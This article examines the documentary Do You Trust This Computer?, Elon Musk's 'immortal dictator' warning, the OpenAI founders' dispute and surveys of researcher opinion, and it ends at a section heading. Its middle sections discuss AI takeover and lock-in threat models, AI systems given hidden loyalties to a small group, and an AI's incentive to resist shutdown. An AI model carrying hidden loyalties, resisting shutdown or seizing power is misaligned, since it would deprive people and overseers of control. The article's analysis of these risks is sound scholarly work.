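# Elon Musk's "immortal dictator" warning in the film Do You Trust This Computer? and the charge of alarmism

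## The film, its release and the case it makes

*Do You Trust This Computer?* is a 78-minute American documentary about artificial intelligence (AI), directed by Chris Paine and written by Mark Monroe. It opened in Los Angeles in April 2018 and reached a much larger audience online that weekend because Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, paid to make it free to watch. Musk is also one of the 26 interviewees listed in the press kit from the film's distributor, Film Platform (2018). Near the end, he warns that an AI far more capable than people could become an "immortal dictator" that nobody could escape. News reports led with the phrase. Some reviewers and AI researchers called the film alarmist, meaning that it raised more alarm than the evidence supported.

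### Paine and Musk

Paine was best known for *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006), about the rise and fall of General Motors' EV1. Paine met Musk while filming it, according to UKTN's *Elon Musk warns AI could become an 'immortal dictator'* (2018). For the sequel, Paine spent three years following Musk and executives at General Motors and Nissan, according to Ceaser's *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011). The two had therefore known each other for about twelve years when the AI film came out, and Musk had already been a leading character in one of Paine's films.

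Two compatible accounts describe how the project began. In the press release *Artificial Intelligence Documentary Do You Trust This Computer?* (Cinetic Media and Papercut Films, 2018), Paine recalls plugging a phone into a laptop, seeing the question that became the title, and realizing that the answer was no. Messenger Mountain News, which interviewed the cinematographer, Thaddeus Wadleigh, traced the film to a January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers and technologists signed an open letter on keeping AI beneficial and Musk announced a $10 million gift for AI safety research. This second account explains why so many of the letter's supporters appear in the film. Shooting took two and a half years. Wadleigh said the crew had expected to show what advanced AI would look like, but found that nobody could tell them.

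By April 2018 Musk had been warning about AI for years. Specktor (2018) reports in *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* that Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. An existential threat is one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. Musk wanted a federal regulator for AI like the one for aviation.

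Musk was also involved in the AI industry. Tesla used AI for its self-driving system, and he had co-founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that aimed to develop AI safely, and left its board in February 2018. He also owned Neuralink, a start-up trying to connect brains directly to computers, which is relevant to the remedy he proposes in the film.

### The release

The producers scheduled the premiere for Thursday 5 April 2018 at the Regency Village Theatre in Los Angeles, followed by a run at Laemmle's Monica Film Center in Santa Monica. After the premiere they announced that the film would stream free until midnight on Saturday, "courtesy of entrepreneur Elon Musk". BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Documentary Now Streaming Online for Free* (2018) reproduces the announcement. In it Musk says AI will affect people's lives in ways "some scary, some good", and that he paid because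 it was important that a lot of people see the film. The announcement does not include the amount. On Friday Musk told Twitter followers that they had until Sunday night to watch it.

Reports disagree about where the film was streamed, but the producers named its own website, which settles the main point. Some accounts say Vimeo, which would fit a Vimeo player on that site. The claim that it streamed on YouTube comes from a Mashable report, which Holley (2018) repeated in the Washington Post in *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence*. Full copies did appear on YouTube, but The Loop, in *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), suspected that they were bootlegs.

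The size of the audience is less clear. Musk tweeted on the Saturday that the film had drawn 5 million views in 36 hours, a figure that Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018) repeated. Some weeks later the producers told Messenger Mountain News that the website had drawn 14 million visitors but the film had been viewed 1.4 million times. Musk may have been counting visits, or including unofficial copies. The producers' count is safer, and it is still very large for a documentary with a single cinema run.

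After the free weekend, the film cost $3.99 to rent. A theatrical cut followed in June, and the film played at Cinema Village in New York in August, with 23 August as the last day, according to Flick Filosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*.

### From search engines to weapons

Readers can follow the film's argument line by line in The Film Collaborative's *AI Theatrical Cut*, a 35-page list of the dialogue. It covers the June version, so parts of it may differ from what people streamed in April. Musk's main passages were in both versions, since Specktor quoted them in April with only slight differences in wording, as did von Aue in *Elon Musk Warns A.I. Superintelligence Could Become "Immortal Dictators"*.

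Paine opens with clips from *The Terminator* and *2001*. Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*, complains that Hollywood has cried wolf so often that the public no longer listens. The benefits come next and fill less than two pages of the list. Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, says such cars can improve people's lives. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who has lost several relatives to road accidents, thinks automation could nearly eliminate them. A doctor describes software that compares one mammogram with a million others. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist and Google engineer, expects machines to extend human intelligence and help stop ageing. The section ends with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, who used to assume that a smarter machine must be a better one but came to find this "a bit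 naïve".

Later scenes, in a classroom and in operating theatres, are friendlier. But two of the three optimists return with more worrying predictions. Thrun says that driverless cars will replace Uber and Lyft drivers, and Horvitz says that in 65 years or so there will be machines beyond human control. GeekWire got the impression that Horvitz and Thrun were less afraid of a machine takeover than the others, but the difference is easy to miss in the film.

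The film's main argument begins with the claim that AI is already everywhere and runs on personal data. Russell points out that most people who use Google do not realize they are using AI. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford describes algorithms that learn that a certain kind of customer will pay two cents more, and adjust the price. He adds that no law dictates how companies may use the data they hold, so the public depends on the companies' good will.

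The underlying technique is machine learning. In older AI, a programmer wrote out the rules, such as which move to make in a given chess position. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples or earn a high score. A neural network is one way of arranging those numbers, loosely inspired by the connections between brain cells, and "deep learning" uses networks with many layers.

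Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain project, gives the film's best illustration. His team built a network that ran on about a thousand computers and fed it YouTube videos for a week. Afterwards they found one unit that responded to human faces and another that responded to cats. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, concludes that "no one really understands how it works". But engineers know exactly how they train a network, though they often cannot look at the millions of numbers that training produces and explain why the network gives a particular answer.

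The film then turns to jobs. James Barrat, author of a book on the dangers of AI, says that four million professional drivers in the United States will be "unemployed soon", along with seven million people in data entry. Ng doubts that a new graduate can count on forty years of reading medical images. The most telling witness is Enrique Jacome, a surgeon who now does nearly all hysterectomies with a robot and about one a year by open surgery, and who admits to no longer remembering how to open patients. Nothing has gone wrong in the operating room, but Jacome has lost the skill needed to return to open surgery.

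Russell classes autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction. He argues that a soldier has to guide or carry an ordinary weapon, but if software can choose targets and fire, one person with a program can attack a whole population. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology (not the philosopher of the same name), doubts that governments' scruples about using such weapons would last. Americans found German submarine attacks horrifying in the First World War, but the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan five hours after Pearl Harbor. In the August 2018 *Director's Statement* on the film's website, Paine named autonomous weapons, not superintelligence, as the film's biggest concern.

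### Superintelligence, the anthill and the atom

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Musk uses the term "digital superintelligence" and describes a system smarter than any person and eventually smarter than everyone combined. Barrat uses the word more loosely, for "anything smarter than us". Nobody had built such a system in 2018. The speakers' examples are systems that beat people at one kind of task: Atari games, Go, poker. Tim Urban, a popular science writer, links these systems to superintelligence by saying that AI may be slow to pick up a new skill but is unstoppable once it does. He is extrapolating from a handful of games, and the rest of this part of the film depends on his claim.

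In the film, Russell and Musk explain why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Russell describes a machine whose makers give it a worthy objective, such as curing cancer, and then discover that its method conflicts with other things they care about. Musk then compares humanity to an anthill in the path of a new road. The builders do not hate ants, but they flatten the anthill and carry on. In the same way, he says, an AI with a goal would destroy humanity "as a matter of course without even thinking about it" if humanity were in its way.

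The comparison is meant to remove malice from the story. Musk argues that indifference is enough to make a machine dangerous, which answers viewers brought up on the Terminator films who might reasonably object that a computer has no hatred or ambition, and so no motive. His argument holds if the machine pursues its goal persistently, the goal conflicts with something people need, nothing in the goal gives weight to human welfare, and the machine is so powerful that human resistance hardly matters. Russell's cancer example makes the second and third conditions plausible, since people who write down an objective usually leave out most of what they value.

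The comparison is weakest on the last condition. Unlike the ants, which had no part in designing the road crew, people choose how to train AI systems, can test them, and can refuse to put them in charge of anything important. Musk needs a separate reason to think that people would lose that advantage, and he offers one candidate. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had software helping to run Google's data centres, and Musk says that a small update could let it take over the whole Google system. This argument is thin because it doesn't explain how access would lead to control.

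Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, then raises the objection that there is no reason to worry if all this is decades or a century away. Russell answers with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms. (The dialogue list has him calling it "moonshot", surely a slip for "moonshine".) The next morning a younger physicist, Leo Szilard, read the remark, took offence, and within months had worked out how to make a nuclear chain reaction. Russell concludes that "three, four breakthroughs of that magnitude" might be all that separates current AI from superintelligence.

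Russell simplifies the story a little. Szilard realized that one neutron might release several more, but he did not know which element would do it. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Still, nine years from "moonshine" to a working reactor is quick. The story weakens the argument Russell is attacking, because an eminent expert's confidence that something cannot happen is weak evidence when all that is missing is an idea nobody has had yet.

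This does not mean that the idea is coming soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades, and he was wrong. Russell also does not explain where the figure of three or four breakthroughs comes from, or how long each might take.

Tegmark's own answer is that if it will take 20 years to learn how to keep AI beneficial, people should start now and not at the last second. This avoids the problem because it needs no forecast that dangerous AI will arrive soon, only the assumptions that safety work is slow and that some of it can usefully begin before the dangerous machine exists. It is the better of the two arguments, but the film gives it only a few seconds. Musk speaks next and gives a deadline instead, saying, "We have five years."

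### Facebook, elections and merging with machines

Paine then returns to the present, showing a surgeon who wonders whether a machine can be compassionate and a laboratory where Hod Lipson of Columbia University builds robots that learn to walk. Kaplan recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when the American stock market lost a trillion dollars in minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. The journalist Hannes Grassegger describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting racist messages within 24 hours.

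The film spends the most time on Facebook. Kosinski explains that the only task of the company's news feed algorithm was to keep users engaged, which it did without understanding whether the news was true. Paine then spends several minutes on Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy whose chief executive boasts on camera of having four or five thousand data points on every American adult. Nolan links the firm to Brexit and Donald Trump's election, though with hedges such as "allegedly" and "if we believe the hype".

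This part rests on a different idea from the anthill. Nolan says AI "won't have to actually be that smart" to disrupt a civilization. The two arguments still share a structure. Like Russell's cancer machine, but on a small scale, the news feed pursues the objective it was given at the expense of things its owners forgot to mention. But someone could accept everything the film says about Facebook and still think superintelligence is a fantasy.

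Late in the film, its speakers propose a remedy, which is for people to merge with AI. Kurzweil looks forward to this as the nearest people can get to God, while Musk says they must "either merge with AI or be left behind". Shivon Zilis of OpenAI argues that people take in plenty of information through their eyes but put it out very slowly, so they need a faster connection if AI is to extend their abilities. Musk, who owned a company that was developing such a connection, concedes that he could be wrong and invites better ideas.

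Musk's other proposal is to "democratize" AI, so that no single company or small group controls a superintelligence and with it the world. If that fails, he fears an immortal dictator, and this warning is the last thing anyone says in the film. It is followed by a caption describing AI as a multi-billion dollar industry "with almost no regulations", and then a dedication to Stephen Hawking, who had died that March.

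## The "immortal dictator" argument, premise by premise

Musk's warning takes up five sentences of The Film Collaborative's dialogue list. He begins by saying that the least scary future he can think of is one in which people have "at least democratized AI". Otherwise, "one company or small group of people" might develop a godlike superintelligence, and then "they" could seize control of the whole planet. A human tyrant, however evil, dies eventually, he says, whereas an AI would live forever. People would then face "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape".

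Musk's argument begins with "they" taking over, meaning the people who own the AI, and ends with "it", the AI itself, as ruler. He doesn't explain how the first leads to the second, and they are different disasters. A company that seizes the world with an obedient AI still has human bosses, who will die, whereas an AI that rules in its own right has taken power from the company as well.

Reporters filled the gap in different ways. Ducharme (2018), in Fortune's *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, took the dictator to be whoever develops the superintelligence. UKTN described authoritarian governments building an AI that would outlast every leader and party, though Musk mentions no governments. GeekWire put an "evil but superintelligent computer" in charge, although Musk's anthill comparison involves no evil. Specktor quoted both halves of the passage but asked readers to picture a network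 of millions of computers running the world's economy and weapons.

On either reading, the argument needs five premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Whoever has it first could overpower everyone else.
3. The ruler would then be the AI, or people who rule through it.
4. Death limits human tyranny, and AI would remove that limit.
5. Nobody could escape afterwards.

### Building it, and building it first

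The premise that superintelligence is possible is easy to grant. The human brain is a physical object, and no known law makes it the upper limit on intelligence. A machine could also outdo people without having better ideas, by running faster or in thousands of copies. These points don't establish when superintelligence will arrive, but the argument doesn't depend on a date, so Musk's "five years" is a separate claim.

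The second premise is much harder to defend. Sean Gourley, an interviewee, asserts it in the film's scenes on weapons, saying that whoever has the best AI "will probably achieve dominance on this planet". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful version in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A project that had one and used it could form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world government would also qualify. For Bostrom, whether a project gains such a lead depends largely on how fast AI improves. If the leader's AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, rivals who are a year behind can't catch up in time, but they would have time if the same change took decades.

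A real lead is not always decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world, partly out of restraint and partly because it had few bombs.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on how AI could speed up technological progress, describes how a modest lead might grow. Suppose groups A and B move along the same growth curve, with A one year ahead. If both grow at a constant percentage rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the ratio rises, even if A attacks no one and innovates no faster than B does at the same stage. Take a curve on which output is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date in years and T is the date at which output would become infinite. A's output divided by B's is then (T − t)/(T − t − 1). Ten years before T, A produces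 11 percent more than B. Two years before T, it produces twice as much, and 1.1 years before, eleven times as much.

No real economy reaches infinity, so the practical question is how long growth could follow such a curve before something slowed it. Critics of the single-winner story point to several obstacles. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that hospitals, firms and armies take a long time to reorganize around an invention, so capability turns into power slowly. There are also physical bottlenecks, since an AI that designs a better chip in an afternoon still has to wait for somebody to build the factory. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that AI progress comes from many small innovations that leak between competitors, which would leave several rival AIs of similar strength.

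If these critics are even half right, I would not expect a sudden single winner, but their arguments don't rule out AI-backed dictatorship within a country. A government could automate its own police even if the wider economy adopts AI slowly, and several winners could each be a dictator at home. Tyranny in one country requires much less than the second premise, which Musk needs for a ruler of the whole world.

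### Who would rule

The two readings of Musk's passage rest on opposite assumptions about control, since people can rule through an AI only if it obeys them, and an AI that obeys them is not itself the ruler.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar work out the first case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and AI that could do their jobs would remove that need. The leaders of a state or company could openly build an AI workforce loyal only to them, keep the most powerful systems for themselves, or plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's comparison of a system with a hidden loyalty to a human spy, because it pretends to serve the law while advancing the interests of a small group. One compromised system could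 pass its loyalty to a whole AI workforce. The AI would only need to be good enough to replace the people a coup leader depends on, not smarter than everyone combined.

The second case is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI that acts against their wishes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the worry that an AI pursuing an objective has a reason to resist being turned off, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. That explains why a machine might take power, but not why it would use that power to govern people. Musk's two images conflict here, because the road builders in his anthill story have no wish to rule the ants. A dictator needs subjects, so an AI dictator would need a goal that involves keeping people around and under orders.

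The most likely source of such a goal is other people, such as a regime that instructs its AI to keep it in power. The first case could also lead to the second. Plotters who hand an army to an AI have to trust it, and if it turns out to be disloyal, their coup puts the AI in power instead of them.

### What death does to a dictatorship

Musk treats the death of a dictator as a release. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, found that it seldom is. They looked at all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and compared them with autocrats who left in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits. By "regime" they mean the group in power and its rules for governing. Their main figures appear in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*:

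| | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Same regime a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Same regime five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of exit | 6% | 32% |
| If the regime fell, share that became democracies | 30% | 46% |

In 13 percent of cases, the regime fell within a year of the leader's natural death, and 30 percent of those fallen regimes gave way to democracy. Natural deaths led to democracy by the following year in about 4 percent of cases, or roughly three of the 79, which is the most relevant figure for Musk's premise. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that the people around the leader want to keep their positions, so they rally behind a successor. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite gave it to the prime minister instead. Two months later, the system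 was intact.

Coups and revolts are often attempts to bring down a regime, so regimes can be expected to do badly after them. A leader who lasts long enough to die in office (16 years on average, against seven for the others) has probably already built a sturdy regime. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't show that a leader's death makes a dictatorship more stable, but the figures do show that waiting for a dictator to die is a poor way to end the regime.

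Part of Musk's premise is still defensible, because a regime can outlive its dictator and become much less brutal. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this point in an Econlib summary (2005) of his essay "The Totalitarian Threat". The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for decades after Stalin, but it killed far fewer people. After Mao, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. A count of surviving regimes misses both changes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found in *After Putin*, using data from 1992 to 2019, that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves office, most of all after a highly personal ruler who held power for twenty years or more. They suspect that some of this is a return to normal, since such rulers become more repressive towards the end.

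An undying ruler would remove that relief, but would also avoid the trouble that succession causes while a ruler is still alive. Dictators avoid naming an heir because the heir may become a rival. Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand Egypt to a son helped turn the elite against him before the 2011 revolution, and the army removed Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

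It is less clear that an AI's aims would stay fixed. Software does not age, but developers often replace it. An AI ruler that upgraded itself would have its own succession problem, since each new version would have to inherit the goals of the last.

Musk's warning focuses on an AI ruler's immortality, but I think its ability to rule without human helpers is more dangerous. Living dictators fall when people stop obeying them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that, among autocrats who had ruled for twenty years or more, protests removed 24 percent and coups 10 percent. Protests usually succeed because the security forces refuse to protect the leader. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) identifies this power to refuse as one of the main things tying governments to human interests, and warns that automated police and armies would weaken it. A mortal dictator with obedient machines would gain the same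 advantage immediately, and could leave the machines to an heir.

### Whether anyone could escape

Lock-in occurs when a regime or set of values becomes so entrenched that it can last indefinitely. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that AI could produce it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.

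Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument is mostly about engineering. Human institutions drift from their original goals because their founders die and successors read the rules differently. An institution run by AGI could store its founding values as data, keep many copies, and repair any copy that no longer matched the rest. If a new situation made the rules unclear, it could restart a copy of the original AI and ask it. It could also use such copies to check that newer systems still held the founding values, and spread them widely enough that no single disaster would destroy them all. They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

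They assume that the institution starts with overwhelming economic and military power and that its AI reliably does what the founders intended. The fifth premise therefore depends on the second, because if there are several rival powers, nobody can lock in the whole world.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes Caplan's view that past totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or because new leaders relaxed them, partly after learning how much better life was elsewhere. A world government would have no foreign enemy and no better-off neighbour. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last a thousand more.

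There are doubts even about a ruler with no rivals. *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* asks why an elite would keep docile subjects for millennia when it could automate whatever it wanted done. That is a fair question about motives, but the elite might get rid of its subjects, which would hardly be better for them. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks what would happen if there were several undying institutions with conflicting values. Nobody really knows whether they would fight, bargain, or settle into a stalemate that is itself a kind of lock-in.

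"Never" is the least certain word in Musk's warning. No institution has lasted a million years, and the argument that one could relies on reasoning about designs nobody has built. But the warning would lose little without the word, because a regime that nobody could remove for three centuries would outlast everyone now alive.

### The "AGI dictatorship" emails and the 2026 trial

The fear that people would use AI to seize power had divided OpenAI's founders before the film. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later the company's chief executive, wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". By 2016 Musk was worrying about an "AI dictatorship" under Google's DeepMind, according to emails reported by Tom's Hardware. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made these exchanges public.

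In 2017 OpenAI's founders realized they would need billions of dollars for computing power and discussed setting up a for-profit company. In a timeline published in December 2024, OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares and absolute control. On 20 September 2017 two of the other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sent an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", which Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. They wrote that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", that Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, and that they feared it too. They therefore thought it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

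ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes another passage, in which they say the proposed terms could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation showed how much control mattered to him. They also had doubts about Altman's motives. Musk replied the same day that he had "had enough" and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

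Brockman and Sutskever argued in the email that institutions should not make safety depend on the good intentions of whoever is in charge. Musk was applying the same reasoning to Google. The email does not prove that he wanted to rule anyone.

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). The 2017 talks came up again at the three-week trial in Oakland, California. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit himself, provided he controlled it, and had left the board when the others refused, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

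In notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI published beside an extract from Musk's court filing, Musk talks about moving from a non-profit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a corporation. His filing stressed the philanthropy, while OpenAI highlighted the reference to a corporation. A journal entry Brockman wrote in November 2017 also hurt OpenAI. In it, he acknowledged that the founders could not credibly claim to be committed to a non-profit if they became a benefit corporation a few months later.

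On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk called it a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. The trial put the struggle over control on the public record, but because the case was decided on timing, the court never had to rule on whether it would have been safe for Musk to have control.

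### Testing Musk's remedies

Spreading AI widely is a sensible response to the danger of a human dictator. If many groups have comparable systems, none can easily overpower the rest. But if a small lead can grow into a decisive one, as the second premise implies, sharing the technology once is not enough. The others have to keep up, which takes data centres and money as well as published research, and the leader can use everything the others publish while keeping its own best work secret. Giving the public access to a chatbot would not help, since the company that runs it still controls it.

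The same remedy could backfire against an AI that rules in its own right, because more groups with powerful systems means more chances for one of them to lose control. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness makes a monopoly less likely but also makes the race closer, which leaves developers less time for safety. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour a narrower approach, in which several institutions share access to the most dangerous capabilities and check one another's systems for hidden loyalties. This approach fits Musk's fear of a small group better than his own slogan does.

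His other remedy, merging with AI, is harder to reconcile with his premises. He says in the film that AI must not be "the Other" but "must be Us". But he also describes a superintelligence as smarter than all humans combined. A faster connection to such a system would not make the brain itself faster, so the human half would slow the combined system down. Pure AI systems would not have this handicap. The connection might also work in both directions. Jonathan Nolan, who appears in the film, told Musk at a conference that March that he would keep his own brain "air-gapped", or off any network.

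The first people to merge with AI would presumably be few, perhaps the owners of the company that makes the implants. If merging worked as well as Musk hopes, they would have the powers of a superintelligence and, if Kurzweil is right about ageing, would not die of old age. This small group of humans would then be the immortal dictator, which joins the two halves of Musk's warning in a way he does not mention.

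## What reviewers and AI researchers objected to

Most critics liked the film, although few were enthusiastic. Rotten Tomatoes counts nine of 13 reviews as positive, or 69 percent, so one changed verdict would move the score by almost eight points. Ken Jaworowski of the New York Times found the film "sleek and engaging", and John DeFore of the Hollywood Reporter considered it more thoughtful than some of its predecessors. Avi Offer of NYC Movie Guru called it shallow and gave it four out of ten.

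Few reviewers or AI researchers tried to show that the film was alarmist in the strict sense, which would have required them to say how much alarm the evidence supports. A film's tone alone doesn't show whether it is alarmist in this sense. Most of the complaints were about other things, such as what Paine left out or whom he failed to question.

Little direct criticism of the film from AI researchers is on record. The main source is miTech-update's *This Elon Musk-Approved Documentary Focuses on the Wrong Bits of AI* (2018), a repost of a review that seems to have come from The Verge. The reviewer writes that scientists on Twitter called the film "gratuitous fear-mongering" and a "really good comedy", but doesn't name them. The only researcher named is Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, who criticized the casting. Of the 26 people interviewed, 23 are men, which Gebru called a "difficult feat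 to achieve". The cast list in Anderson's *From the Laptop Down* (2018) matches this count. The three women are Rana el Kaliouby, Christine Fox and Shivon Zilis.

Other well-known objections were to Musk rather than the film. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticized Musk's speeches in July 2017, nine months before the premiere. In 2018 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, advised people to ignore Musk's fears because Musk was not a computer scientist, according to a ZDNet report cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The Flick Filosopher reviewer thought Paine should have included Schmidt's disagreement, but noted that someone from Google could be expected to disagree. Schmidt's reason was weak, because Stuart Russell is a computer scientist and shares Musk's fear. By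 2023 Schmidt himself was calling AI an existential risk.

### What researchers believed

The miTech-update reviewer called Musk's warning an "incomplete, misleading summary" of what the AI community believes. The reviewer said many experts accept that superintelligence could be a threat, but quickly add that current technology can't produce conscious machines and that algorithmic policing and automated surveillance are more pressing. The point about consciousness is irrelevant, because the anthill argument only requires a machine that pursues a goal, and a chess program does that without being conscious.

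In 2016, while Paine was making the film, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, asking how things would turn out if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates were 5 percent for an outcome as bad as human extinction, 25 percent for a good outcome and 20 percent for an extremely good one. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) note in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that writers on AI risk often cite the 5 percent figure.

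The reviewer was therefore right that the typical researcher didn't expect a catastrophe. But a 5 percent chance of extinction is alarming. *Nature*'s editors complained in 2023 of "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, rests on the basic rule of risk management that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that rule, a film about superintelligence was justified in 2018.

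Musk's certainty was harder to defend. The median researcher in 2016 gave machines an even chance of reaching that level in about 45 years, whereas Musk's deadline is five years, and he puts the chance of superintelligence in his lifetime at "one hundred percent". Nobody in the film disputes this, although Paine included Andrew Ng, a prominent sceptic. Ng had said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In The Film Collaborative's dialogue list, he talks about *Jeopardy!*, cats and radiology, but never about superintelligence.

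Some researchers distrust the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that Kambhampati led, declined to take part in the 2023 round because so many questions took what he called the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed that round was asked two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four wordings. The median answer was 5 percent for three wordings and 10 percent for the fourth.

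That deals with the wording, but not with people who, like Dietterich, reject the premise and don't answer. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and heard from 2,778, or roughly one in seven. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that instead used open questions to ask researchers what worried them. They tended to name misinformation, job losses and surveillance. The two findings are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about harm that is already happening. The reviewer attributed a similar view to experts in 2018.

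Opinion has since moved closer to Musk's view. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the year by which the median researcher saw an even chance of human-level AI fell from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of those surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

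The warnings became blunter in 2026. After an Anthropic researcher warned of human extinction that September, Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date. These estimates come from people who chose to work on AI safety, so they are a poor guide to opinion across the whole field. But more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a November 2026 survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026,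 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried, and offers this as one explanation for the disagreement. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people, or perhaps only people who already find them plausible study them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

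Researchers have also come to share Musk's worry about "one company or small group of people". For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025. The interviewees' most common concerns included concentration of power and AI-assisted progress out of public view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, also in 2025, ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe harms to expect from AI in the next five years, along with weapons and false information. These later findings don't show that the film fairly represented what researchers thought in 2018.

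### Biased algorithms and the distraction argument

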